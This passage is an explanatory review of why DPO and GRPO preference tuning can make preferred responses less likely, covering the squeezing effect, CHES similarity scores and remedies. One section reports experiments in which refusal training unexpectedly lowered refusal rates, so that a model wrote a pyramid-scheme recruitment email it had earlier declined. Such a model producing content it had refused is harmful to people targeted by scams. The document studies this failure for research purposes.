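| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Push against token 4 | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| Push against token 1 | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| Push against token 4 and for token 2 | 0.523 | 0.407 | 0.067 | 0.003 |

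In the second row, training pushes down a token that was already rare. That token's probability was only 0.01, yet token 1 gains 0.10. Most of the gain comes from tokens 2 and 3, which lose about a third of their probability even though nothing pushed them down. Their logits rose, but token 1's logit rose much more. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, because the push squeezes probability into the token that was already the most likely.

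For a small push against token $y$, another token $i$ gains only if

$$\pi_i+\pi_y>\sum_j\pi_j^2$$

The sum on the right is the chance that two independent draws from the model give the same token. It is close to one if the model puts nearly all its probability on a single token and close to zero if it spreads its probability widely. The sum is 0.538 at the start of the example, so a push against token 4 can raise only a token with a probability above 0.528. A push against token 1 raises every other token, as the third row shows, because they all meet the condition.

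Ren and Sutherland found the same pattern in a small classifier with 50 classes. When the classifier began with nearly equal probabilities, pushing down one class spread the lost probability evenly over the rest. When it began with a few likely classes, pushing down the most likely one mostly raised the others in that group. But pushing down a class with a probability of roughly 1 in 100,000 lowered the probability of every class except the most likely one, including classes that had been fairly likely.

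This matters for preference tuning because the rejected responses in off-policy data come from people or other models. They contain many tokens that the model being trained would almost never produce, and pushing down such unlikely tokens causes the worst squeezing.

### Why the upward push doesn't always protect the preferred response

DPO also pushes the preferred response up. In the last row of the table, an equal upward push on token 2, the preferred token, doubles its probability to 0.41. The two pushes cancel on every other logit, as in the earlier example with three kinds of response. For a small step, the log-probability of the preferred token then changes in proportion to $1-\pi^++\pi^-$, which is always positive. So when both tokens follow the same text and the logits are independent, DPO always raises the preferred token's probability.

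Neither condition holds for long in a real language model. The logits are not independent, because the model computes each one as the inner product of the token's vector and the hidden state, which is the model's internal representation of the text so far. Changing the hidden state moves the logits of many tokens at once, by amounts that depend on how similar their vectors are. This is how "Yes" could become so unlikely in Razin and colleagues' single-token experiments, where both tokens followed the same prompt.

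The second condition fails as soon as two longer responses diverge. After the first different word, the tokens in each response follow different text, so the two pushes act in different places and no longer cancel exactly. Suppose both responses continue with the same word. The model gives it a probability of 0.9 after the preferred text and 0.6 after the rejected text, and a single alternative gets the rest. The upward push on the word's logit is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the downward push is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the model treats the two texts so similarly that each push applies fully after both, the net push after the preferred text is −0.3 on this word and +0.3 on the alternative. The word's probability after the preferred text then falls from 0.90 to 0.83.

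Yuan and colleagues proved a general version of this for responses that differ in one word, assuming that the model gives the shared words after the difference a higher probability when they follow the preferred text. Training leaves the probabilities of the words before the difference unchanged, makes the preferred version of the differing word more likely, and makes every shared word after it less likely. If the shared ending is long enough, these decreases outweigh the gain on the differing word and the preferred response becomes less likely overall, as happened in the tweet experiment.

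Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the two pushes cancel when the preceding text is identical. They analyze only the negative push and leave the interaction between the two to future work. Squeezing explains how a push against a rare token can lower the probability of many other tokens, but explaining why the preferred response's tokens are among them requires something like entanglement.

### Tracking hundreds of other responses

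Ren and Sutherland then looked for squeezing in Pythia and Qwen1.5 language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the two training responses and various others, including paraphrases of both, answers to unrelated questions and the words of the preferred response in random order.

Nearly all the texts tracked during DPO became less likely. The preferred response's probability typically rose at first and then fell, which would make sense if the rejected response's gradient grows during training. Paraphrases of the preferred response fell faster than the response itself because they got no direct upward push. Paraphrases of the rejected response fell faster still. Training never used any of the paraphrases, so the upward push on the preferred response and the downward push on the rejected one must both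 have spread to similar texts.

The missing probability went to the tokens the model rated most likely. Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the most likely token at each position of the preferred response. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The log-probability of the preferred response itself had risen more slowly during SFT, from −130 to −90. The most likely token at a given position need not belong to a good or even sensible answer.

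More SFT before DPO made the falls steeper. Ren and Sutherland also attribute this to squeezing, because long SFT concentrates the model's probability on fewer tokens and eventually makes rejected responses less likely.

### Training on the bad answers first

If squeezing is worst for rejected responses that are already unlikely, making them more likely before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland tested this counterintuitive remedy on Qwen1.5-1.8B by running SFT on both the preferred and rejected responses before running DPO as usual. Entanglement is another reason to expect a benefit, because a more likely rejected response tends to have a smaller gradient.

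The log-probabilities of the tracked responses, including the preferred ones, then fell more slowly during DPO, and the log-probability of the most likely tokens ended up lower than with the standard procedure. Two language models compared the resulting models' answers with those of the standard models on about 1,000 test questions. The table shows the share of comparisons won by the models trained with the remedy.

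| Passes of DPO | Judge: GPT-3.5 Turbo | Judge: Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The model with the extra SFT was slightly worse before DPO, as one would expect after training on bad answers. It was better after DPO, though the size of the gain differed between the two judges. Adding the rejected responses also doubled the number of SFT examples, so some of the benefit could come from the additional training on relevant text.

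Two later methods address the same weakness. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) train models that take images as well as text, and shrink the rejected part of the DPO loss towards zero when the rejected response is already unlikely. On COCO, a standard image-captioning test, their method achieved a CIDEr score of 142.6, compared with 136.9 for DPO. The method also changes the SFT stage, but they credit most of the gain to the weaker push against the rejected response.

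In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) changed how training computes each update but kept the data and the loss formula the same. Their analysis of the squeezing effect shows that pushing against the rejected response makes errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. They therefore compute the gradient after slightly shifting the parameters of the model's last layer, which dampens movement in those directions and adds only 2–3% to the training time. With Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR, this raised the probability of preferred summaries and stopped the model's most likely responses from becoming even more likely.

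That result helps to separate the first two views. The loss still depended only on the margin, so it constrained the absolute level no more than before, yet the probability of the preferred responses moved in the other direction. The update must therefore strongly affect the final level. The effect on quality is less certain. On TL;DR, the modified models won 89.6% of comparisons with the SFT model, against 84.2% for plain DPO. On a dialogue dataset they won 72.3%, against 70.5% for plain DPO, and only one of the four shift sizes that Luo and colleagues tried gave a higher win rate than plain DPO.

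### Negative gradients without pairs

Reinforcement learning offers another test, because it can use negative gradients without any preference pairs. A popular method for training models to reason is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often eight, and an automatic checker marks each one right or wrong. Training then pushes right answers up and wrong answers down. If a fraction $p$ of the answers is right, the weights are

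$$\text{right: }\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\qquad\qquad\text{wrong: }-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

When six of eight answers are right, each right answer has a weight of 0.58 and each wrong one has a weight of −1.73, so the rarer kind gets the stronger push. Because all the answers are on-policy, squeezing should be milder than with off-policy pairs, but right and wrong answers to the same question can still have overlapping gradients.

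Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured the effect directly in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, using three small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each mathematics question, they made a single GRPO update on that question alone, recorded how the log-probability of the right answers changed, and then reset the model. In one model, the right answers became less likely on a significant share of questions, while in the other two, the likelihood of many right answers barely rose. They named this pattern lazy likelihood displacement, a broader term than likelihood displacement in DPO because it also covers increases that are too small.

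Repeating the updates without the push against wrong answers generally made the right answers gain far more in likelihood, on many questions several times as much. This is very direct evidence for the second view, because the model, the question and the right answers were all the same. For one model, though, the right answers to some questions gained less without the push.

The questions with the smallest gains had wrong answers that were nearly right. One question asks how many odd primes there are below 30. A wrong answer explains the method and lists the primes correctly up to 23, but leaves out 29 and gives 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalizes every token of that answer equally, including the correct steps. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) shows how much good reasoning such answers can contain. In that paper, a 14-billion-parameter model that went through SFT on only wrong answers still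 improved substantially and came within 5–10% of one trained on right answers.

Deng, Ren and colleagues removed the penalty only from the tokens in wrong answers that most held back the right ones. The right answers then gained more probability on every question they tested, and removing the penalty from the same number of random tokens helped much less. In full training runs, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than with GRPO. The smallest of these gains comes mostly from one extra problem solved on AIME, a 30-question competition.

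Removing the negative push entirely lowered one model's average score from 41.1 to 39.8, even though it had raised the probability of right answers in the one-step tests. Evidently, a higher probability for the right answers in the training data does not guarantee a better model.

### When pushing down is enough

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models only on their wrong answers. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems. The columns give the percentage of problems the model solves in one attempt and the percentage it solves at least once in 256 attempts.

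| Training | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| Both, with right answers weighted at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 |

Without training towards any right answer, the model did almost as well on the first attempt as it did with GRPO, and its answers lost none of their variety over 256 attempts. Training only on right answers made the model repeat the solutions it had already found.

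Zhu and colleagues explain this with essentially the same softmax arithmetic that Ren and Sutherland use. A push against one token raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities. Ren and Sutherland consider this a hazard because it favours whatever the model already prefers, whereas Zhu and colleagues consider that an advantage because the model's other preferences are mostly sensible. Zhu and colleagues are right when the model is good to begin with and the penalised tokens are fairly likely. Their model already solved 63% of the problems at the first attempt, and tokens are usually fairly likely when the model has just produced them. In the third row of the four-token table, which shows a likely token being penalised, every alternative gains.

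On-policy training doesn't guarantee the second condition. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train models that use a search engine before answering. The model would not have written the search results itself, and its own next words become less likely with each round of results. All four Qwen2.5 models collapsed within 300 steps of training. In the run the paper examines most closely, the probability of right answers first stagnated, declined between about steps 60 and 120 while the reward was still rising, then plunged as the gradients exploded. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a correct search, so GRPO was regularly penalizing correct searches.

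Penalizing any drop in the probability of right answers prevented the collapse in all four models. With this penalty, the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.480 on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 0.350 for the best published GRPO checkpoint from before the collapse. This suggests that the falling probability helped cause the collapse, although such a penalty also slows changes to the model in general. Negative gradients can't be the whole explanation, because PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that also lowers the probability of poor answers, is comparatively stable on the same task.

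Avoiding nearly right answers as rejected responses would reduce the drag, but it could also remove the most useful training data. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn substantially more from nearly right answers than from random wrong ones. The paper even trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, the kind that held back the right answers most in the one-step tests.

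## Pairs that are too alike cause the worst falls

On the third view, training pairs whose two responses are too alike cause the fall in the preferred response's probability. The mechanism is the same as in the second view, but developers should fix it by changing the data rather than the loss.

Similarity between responses is hard to define. Researchers have measured it by counting the words that differ and by comparing the model's internal representations, quality ratings and probabilities. Pairs that are close by one measure are often not close by another.

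### Counting edits

Arka Pal and colleagues, who first reported the fall in *Smaug*, blamed pairs with a small edit distance. This is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one response into the other, usually divided by the length of the text. Two solutions to an arithmetic problem that differ in a single digit have a tiny edit distance because they share nearly all their tokens, as in the tweet experiment. Pal and colleagues showed in controlled settings that training on such pairs can make the preferred response less likely.

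Other early papers suggested more possible causes. Tajwar and colleagues also pointed to similar responses, along with the model's limited capacity and the presence of many training examples. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues suspected the SFT stage before DPO.

### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications in their single-token experiments. They trained each model on one prompt at a time, so no other examples could interfere, and the two responses shared no wording. Each prompt contained a statement, in some cases one expressing the belief that the ends justify the means, and the model had to answer whether it would say something like that. Training consisted of a short round of SFT and then 100 steps of DPO.

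The preferred token still became less likely. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never" as an answer to an objectionable statement, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. In Gemma-2B, the same pair lowered the probability of "No" from 0.65 to 0.44, and "yes" and "Yeah" became more likely. The preferred token's probability also fell in models that had skipped SFT, so SFT can't be a necessary cause. It fell under IPO too, a relative of DPO with a squared loss. Across the models, displacement was mostly benign when the two tokens had opposite meanings and often catastrophic when they had similar ones.

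The timing makes the OLMo result less alarming than it looks. The figures 0.85 and 0.01 are the start and end of the largest fall between any two points in training. "Yes" rose early in all eight runs with a stable loss, gaining 0.40 on average in the first 5 steps. By step 25 it was no longer among the top three gainers in any run. Instead, "no" and "No" with a space before them had gained 0.90 and 0.09. These are different tokens from plain "No" but mean the same thing, so most of the probability ended up on the right answer.

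Llama-3-8B, which learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", behaved similarly. At step 5, "No" and "Never" were each among the tokens whose probability had risen most in only one of five stable runs. By step 25, "Sure" was far above its starting level in all five. On a single prompt, the probability of the opposite answer did jump, but only briefly.

### How preferring "No" to "Never" can favour "Yes"

Razin and colleagues also worked out when the preferred token falls. Let $w$ be a token's output vector and $h$ the hidden state, so that their inner product is the token's logit. The analysis treats both as numbers that training can change freely, which leaves out the network that produces the hidden state, and it assumes very small training steps. For one prompt with single-token responses, the log-probability of the preferred token then changes at the rate

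$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\pi^+=c\Big[m-(1-\pi^++\pi^-)\,\langle w^+,w^-\rangle-\sum_{z}\pi_z\,\langle w_z,\;w^+-w^-\rangle\Big]$$

$$m=(1-\pi^+)\|w^+\|^2+\pi^-\|w^-\|^2+(1-\pi^++\pi^-)\|h\|^2$$

Here $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected tokens, the sum runs over all other tokens $z$, and $c$ is positive. The term $m$ is never negative, so it can only raise the preferred token's probability. An overlap between the output vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens can lower that probability, as can a likely third token whose output vector points in the direction $w^+-w^-$.

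The last part of $m$ comes from changes to the output vectors, and the rest of the formula comes from changes to the hidden state. If training changed only the output vectors, just that part would remain, and the preferred token could never become less likely.

A second theorem describes which tokens gain. For any token $z$ other than the two in the pair,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\pi_z=c\,\big[\langle w_z,\;w^+-w^-\rangle+\text{a constant shared by all such tokens}\big]$$

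This follows because DPO moves the hidden state along the difference $w^+-w^-$. The tokens whose output vectors point most strongly in that direction gain the most, whatever they mean.

An example with two-dimensional vectors shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the output vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1.5, −0.5) for "Never" and (−1, 0.2) for "Yes". "No" and "Never" point in roughly the same direction and "Yes" points the other way, as their meanings would suggest. The model initially gives the three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, in that order. In training, "No" is the preferred response and "Never" is the rejected one, and only the hidden state changes.

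The direction of movement is "No" minus "Never", or (−0.5, 0.5). Each time the hidden state moves by this amount, the logit of "No" changes by −0.5, that of "Never" by −1.0 and that of "Yes" by +0.6:

| Moves along "No" minus "Never" | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

After three moves, "No" is nine times as likely as "Never", up from twice as likely, so the loss has fallen as intended. But the model now outputs "Yes" 80% of the time. The subtraction removed most of what "No" and "Never" have in common, including the part that makes both negative answers, and what was left happened to point towards "Yes".

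"No" rises very slightly at first, to just over 0.60. At the start, leaving out the part of the formula for output vectors, the upward term is 1.15 and the two downward terms are 1.05 and 0.06. As "Yes" becomes more likely, the second downward term grows until the two together exceed the upward term, and "No" starts to fall.

If the training pair is instead "No" over "Yes", and the hidden state moves far enough to widen the margin by the same 1.5 nats, the probabilities become 0.56 for "No", 0.42 for "Never" and 0.02 for "Yes". "No" still loses a little, but the probability shifts to "Never", which is also an acceptable answer. This matches the experiments, where displacement was usually benign for pairs with opposite meanings.

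Razin and colleagues found evidence of this in real models by splitting the difference $w^+-w^-$ into a part parallel to the preferred token's vector and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer in all six combinations of model and pair that they report. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, its length was 3.14, compared with 0.16 for the parallel part. This shows that DPO moves the hidden state largely in directions unrelated to the preferred token. A longer perpendicular part doesn't predict which tokens will gain probability, because it also occurred for "Yes" over "No", where most of the displacement was benign.

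### A similarity score for whole responses

For responses of many tokens, the hidden states matter as well as the output vectors. Let $h^+_k$ be the hidden state from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred response, and $h^-_k$ the same for the rejected response. A third theorem adds a further downward pull on the preferred response, of size

$$\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^-_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k,h^-_{k'}\rangle\;-\;\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^+_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k,h^+_{k'}\rangle$$

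The first sum compares every position in the preferred response with every position in the rejected one. The second compares the preferred response with itself. The coefficients lie between −2 and 2 and depend on how the model's predictions at the two positions differ from the tokens that actually follow. Computing them all would be laborious. Razin and colleagues found that on average over 69% of them were positive in their models and datasets, so they set every one to 1. This gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

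$$\text{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2,\qquad H^+=\sum_k h^+_k,\quad H^-=\sum_k h^-_k$$

A higher CHES score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The formula has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, in which that probability falls if $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$ exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$. CHES replaces the gradients with sums of hidden states, which take less computation because they need only one forward pass over each response and no training step.

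To test the score, the group computed it for every pair in 5,000 examples from UltraFeedback and in the human judgements from AlpacaFarm. They then picked 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest score, and trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset for one pass. They did the same with two rival measures, normalized edit distance and the inner product of the two responses' last hidden states.

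For every model on UltraFeedback, the higher a subset's CHES score, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell, and it rose on the subset with the lowest scores. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO. The rival measures, edit distance and last hidden state, had almost no predictive value. The preferred responses became more likely on nearly all of the subsets chosen using either one, and the few falls were small.

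The test is therefore evidence against edit distance as a general explanation, but it doesn't refute the controlled experiments by Pal and colleagues, because two responses in a general-purpose dataset seldom differ by only a word or two.

CHES also measures something besides similarity. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden states in Llama-3-8B were positive on UltraFeedback, so every extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. If all hidden states were the same vector of length one, the score for a preferred response of $n^+$ tokens and a rejected one of $n^-$ tokens would be

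$$n^+n^--(n^+)^2=n^+(n^--n^+)$$

This depends only on length, and the extreme examples fit the formula. One of Gemma-2B's highest-scoring pairs has two tutorials on braiding hair, with 268 tokens in the preferred one and 564 in the rejected one. One of Llama-3-8B's lowest-scoring pairs has a 508-token recipe for crab bisque as the preferred response and a 16-token non-answer as the rejected one. The percentile test didn't include the difference in length for comparison, so it remains unclear how much of the score's success comes from length alone.

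For filtering data, the group used a version that replaces the sums of hidden states with averages, which removes most of this bias.

### Training a model to refuse made it comply

Razin and colleagues then looked for catastrophic displacement in safety training. They trained two small models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse dangerous requests more often, though both already refused most of them. They used about 370 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of refusal behaviour. The model being trained wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. A refusal counted as better than a non-refusal, and a reward model broke ties.

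For over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. One prompt asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama-3-8B-Instruct declined twice in nearly the same words, but after DPO it wrote the email.

Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They fell by similar amounts on test prompts. A trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain this, because the models were trained only to refuse. Using a reward model to break ties doesn't explain it either, because breaking ties at random gave similar results.

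This resembles the case of "No" over "Never". Training a model to prefer one refusal to another pushes it away from what the two have in common, most importantly that they refuse. But this can't fully explain the drop in refusals, because the group also trained the models separately on pairs of refusals and pairs of non-refusals, and the refusal rate fell both times. Lowering the probability of one harmful answer relative to another apparently didn't make refusals more likely.

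Their settings probably made the effect larger. They chose the highest learning rate at which the loss still ended lower than it began, which was 50 times the rate in the percentile test. Training at a lower rate might have preserved more refusals.

### Filtering, an extra loss term, or better data

The group compared three remedies. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. The second kept all the pairs and added an SFT term, which rewards the model directly for making the preferred response more likely. The third replaced the data with "gold" pairs, each with one refusal and one harmful answer that other models had written and people had labelled.

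| Training | Gemma-2B-IT, change in preferred (nats) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, change in preferred (nats) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger rise than with SFT term |

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, even though the researchers had tuned the weight of that term for the highest refusal rate. Yet filtering didn't stop displacement, since the preferred responses still became much less likely. It seems to have shifted the lost probability to other refusals instead of harmful answers. This is strong evidence that a drop in the probability of preferred responses and harm to the model are separate problems, and that the second can be fixed without fixing the first.

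Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to score lower than pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals, so the filter mostly kept pairs with a real contrast. But the judge's labels already identify those pairs, and the experiment doesn't show how much the score adds.

The filter also kept only 5% of the training set, or about 18 pairs. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusals dropped again when the group kept more. With batches of 32, one pass over 18 pairs is a single update, compared with about 12 for the full set. Some of the benefit could therefore come from less training, and the comparison doesn't include a run on equally few pairs picked at random. However, a fall of 46 nats shows that the training on filtered data was far from negligible.

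Training on the gold pairs used a learning rate one-fifth as high, so the absence of harm could be due partly to smaller updates.

Razin and colleagues acknowledge that their theory describes only the direction of change at a single moment and leaves out the network's architecture. They also don't claim that catastrophic displacement is common, since many developers have used DPO successfully. Nobody seems to have repeated the refusal experiment independently or tried it on a much larger model. The closest support from another source is the GRPO work by Deng, Ren and colleagues, which found that nearly right answers did the most to hold back the probability of right ones.

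### Do on-policy pairs help?

The squeezing effect is a reason to use on-policy data, which Tajwar and colleagues also favour. But all the pairs in the refusal experiment were on-policy except the gold pairs, which came from other models and did no damage.

Both findings make sense if sampling from the model has two opposite effects. It avoids the very unlikely tokens that cause the worst squeezing, but it also produces responses that resemble each other, especially once the model is well trained. For example, a model that refuses 80% of the time will usually refuse twice in a row. This is a particular risk in iterative training, where developers repeatedly sample new pairs from the latest model, because each successful round makes the next round's pairs more alike. Sampling more responses per prompt and pairing those that clearly differ would reduce this risk while still avoiding very unlikely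 tokens.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, make a theoretical case for new samples. According to their theorem, one step of DPO makes a response more likely if its win rate in the training data is higher than the rate implied by the current model, and less likely if it is lower. The step has no effect on a response that never appears in the data. A response that appears only as the preferred one wins 100% of the time in the data, and the model's implied rate is always below 100%, so its probability should always rise.

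In practice, the preferred response often doesn't become more likely, and experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest why. After one training step on a single pair, the preferred response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and most other responses hardly changed. One exception was a response similar in meaning to the preferred one, which also became more likely. After one step on many pairs at once, many of the preferred responses became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this to similarities in meaning between responses, which let an update for one pair affect another. Their theorem leaves out such effects.

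This seems to conflict with the single-prompt experiments, where the preferred token fell without any other pairs, but those experiments ran for 100 steps and Kim and colleagues took only one. In many runs, preferred tokens such as "Sure" rose sharply in the first five steps, and "No" in the two-dimensional example also rises before it falls.

Razin and colleagues agree that other pairs can make the fall worse. They proved that, for single-token responses, a second pair can lower the probability of the first pair's preferred token in two situations, provided the hidden states for the two prompts point in similar directions, as they nearly always do. One is when the token preferred for the first prompt is rejected for the second. The other is when the second pair is about different tokens and the model, given the first prompt, already assigns a higher probability to the second pair's preferred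 token than to its rejected one. A developer would therefore have to check more than the similarity within each pair.

Kim and colleagues recommend online DPO as a remedy. In online DPO, the model writes new responses after each round and someone judges them. If probability has drifted to a response that no training pair covers, the model will start producing that response, and the next round of judgements can lower its probability, which a fixed dataset cannot do.

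### Discarding close pairs or learning from them

Refusal training has an unusually clear line between good and bad responses. Razin and colleagues left open whether filtering by CHES also helps with ordinary instructions. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They used AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' tendency to favour long answers.

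| Training | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Plain win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.73 | 10.19 |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37 | 16.77 |
| DPO on 90% of pairs, filtered by CHES | 8.13 | 13.91 |
| DPO on 50% of pairs, filtered by CHES | 6.16 | 11.93 |
| DPO, then SFT on pairs with close ratings | 14.42 | 36.65 |

Filtering made the model worse, and stronger filtering made it worse still. This is the only direct challenge to CHES so far, but it has weaknesses. The standard error for DPO is about 1.3 points, so the gap between the second and third rows could be chance. Other researchers trained and released the DPO model in the second row, possibly with different settings. If the filter used the raw score rather than the length-normalized one, it would also have favoured pairs with long preferred responses, which are poor training for a length-controlled test. The comparison measures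 the quality of answers to ordinary questions, so it doesn't contradict the finding that high-scoring pairs cause the largest falls in the probability of preferred responses. It does suggest that those pairs can contain useful information.

The last row is the method that Pang, Zhu and colleagues propose. They use DPO on pairs whose quality ratings are far apart, then run SFT on the preferred responses of the 7,387 pairs whose ratings are closest. SFT doesn't push down rejected responses, so it can't drag the preferred ones down with them. But the gains are fragile. When they moved about 18,700 pairs to the SFT stage, the length-controlled win rate dropped to 6.48%, and at about 30,700 pairs it was 3.80%, no better than before preference tuning. On Arena-Hard, another test with a judge model, the method won 16.6% of comparisons, while plain DPO won 20.4%.

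Close ratings are also a poor guide to similar content, since two excellent answers can have the same rating but completely different content. Pang, Zhu and colleagues found that pairs with closer ratings tended to be further apart according to a separate model that represents texts as vectors. When they used that distance to choose the pairs for SFT, the length-controlled win rate was 8.75%, lower than with plain DPO. Their result therefore applies more to pairs that are hard to judge than to pairs that are alike as measured by CHES.

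The ComPO method keeps the close pairs but replaces the DPO loss on them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a close pair as one whose two responses have similar log-probabilities under the reference model. The earlier conference paper, *ComPO* (2025), sets the cutoff at a difference of 3. It acknowledges that this is a weaker measure of similarity than CHES, but it is easy to compute.

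The rest of the pairs go through DPO or a similar method. For the close ones, the procedure tries many small random changes to the model's output layer (1,600 to 1,800 in the conference paper) and checks whether each one makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It adds up the changes that pass, subtracts those that fail, and keeps only the largest entries of the result. This gives an estimate of a good direction for updating the model, which then takes a step that way. The check is called a comparison oracle because the procedure uses only the outcome of each comparison and never computes the gradient of a loss.

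The test is stricter than the DPO loss, because a change that makes both responses less likely fails the test even if the margin grows. Altering only the output layer also leaves the hidden states unchanged. In the single-token theory, the preferred token's probability can't fall when the hidden states are fixed, even with DPO, so the choice of layer may account for part of the protection.

Chen and colleagues report higher length-controlled win rates than existing methods on models from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They say more cautiously that the changes in likelihood for individual pairs are consistent with less displacement. They also point out that filtering removes close pairs from training, so the model loses whatever it could have learned from them.

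## The fall is often expected and harmless

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues argued in *From r to Q* that the mathematics of DPO gives reason to expect the fall after the usual SFT, whereas the explanations so far treat it as a fault in the loss, the update or the data. They headed that part of the paper "Likelihoods should decrease when using DPO". A separate argument is that most prompts have many good answers, so the probability of the few in the training data is a poor measure of the model.

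### Why the average has to fall

Take the responses that the reference model itself produces, and average the change in their log-probability:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\Delta(y)\big]=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

The last step inverts the fraction, which flips the sign and leaves the definition of a KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative, so this average is never positive. It is zero when training begins, and any change to the model's probabilities makes it negative. This happens because a model can only raise some probabilities by lowering others, and the logarithm falls more when a probability decreases than it rises when that probability increases by the same amount.

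The same reasoning can extend from the reference model's own responses to the preferred ones. Developers often run SFT on the preferred responses before DPO, as the original DPO paper recommended. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the SFT loss equals the KL divergence from the data to the model, plus a constant, so a model that minimized it perfectly would produce responses just like those in the data. The preferred responses would then be typical samples from the reference model, and their average log-probability would have to fall during DPO.

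The match is never perfect, and a little algebra shows how much that matters. If $p$ is the distribution of preferred responses, then

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p}\big[\Delta(y)\big]=\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

The first term is the distance that SFT left between the reference model and the preferred responses. The average log-probability of those responses can rise by at most this distance, so if the distance is zero, the average can only stay the same or fall.

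Tajwar and colleagues objected in a footnote that the argument requires the reference model to match the preferred responses in the dataset exactly, and they doubted that even SFT on those responses would achieve this. With one preferred response per prompt, the first term is that response's negative log-probability, which was around 250 nats in the GPT-2 example. The argument is more convincing for preferred responses that the model hasn't trained on, because these are new samples from the source that SFT taught it to imitate.

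Tajwar and colleagues also point out that both responses in a pair often come from the reference model. The identity then applies to the two together, so their average changes can't add up to more than zero. The preferred responses can rise by 3 nats on average as long as the rejected ones fall by at least 3, and developers want the rejected ones to fall. *MaPPO* (2025) therefore overstates the argument by saying it shows that DPO "inevitably" lowers the probability of the preferred response.

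### Training with and without SFT

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tested their prediction by repeating their run on Reddit summaries without SFT. The average implicit reward then showed little trend. The implicit reward of the preferred summaries stayed above zero, whereas it had fallen in the run after SFT. In a robotics task trained with a related method, implicit rewards rose when there was no SFT.

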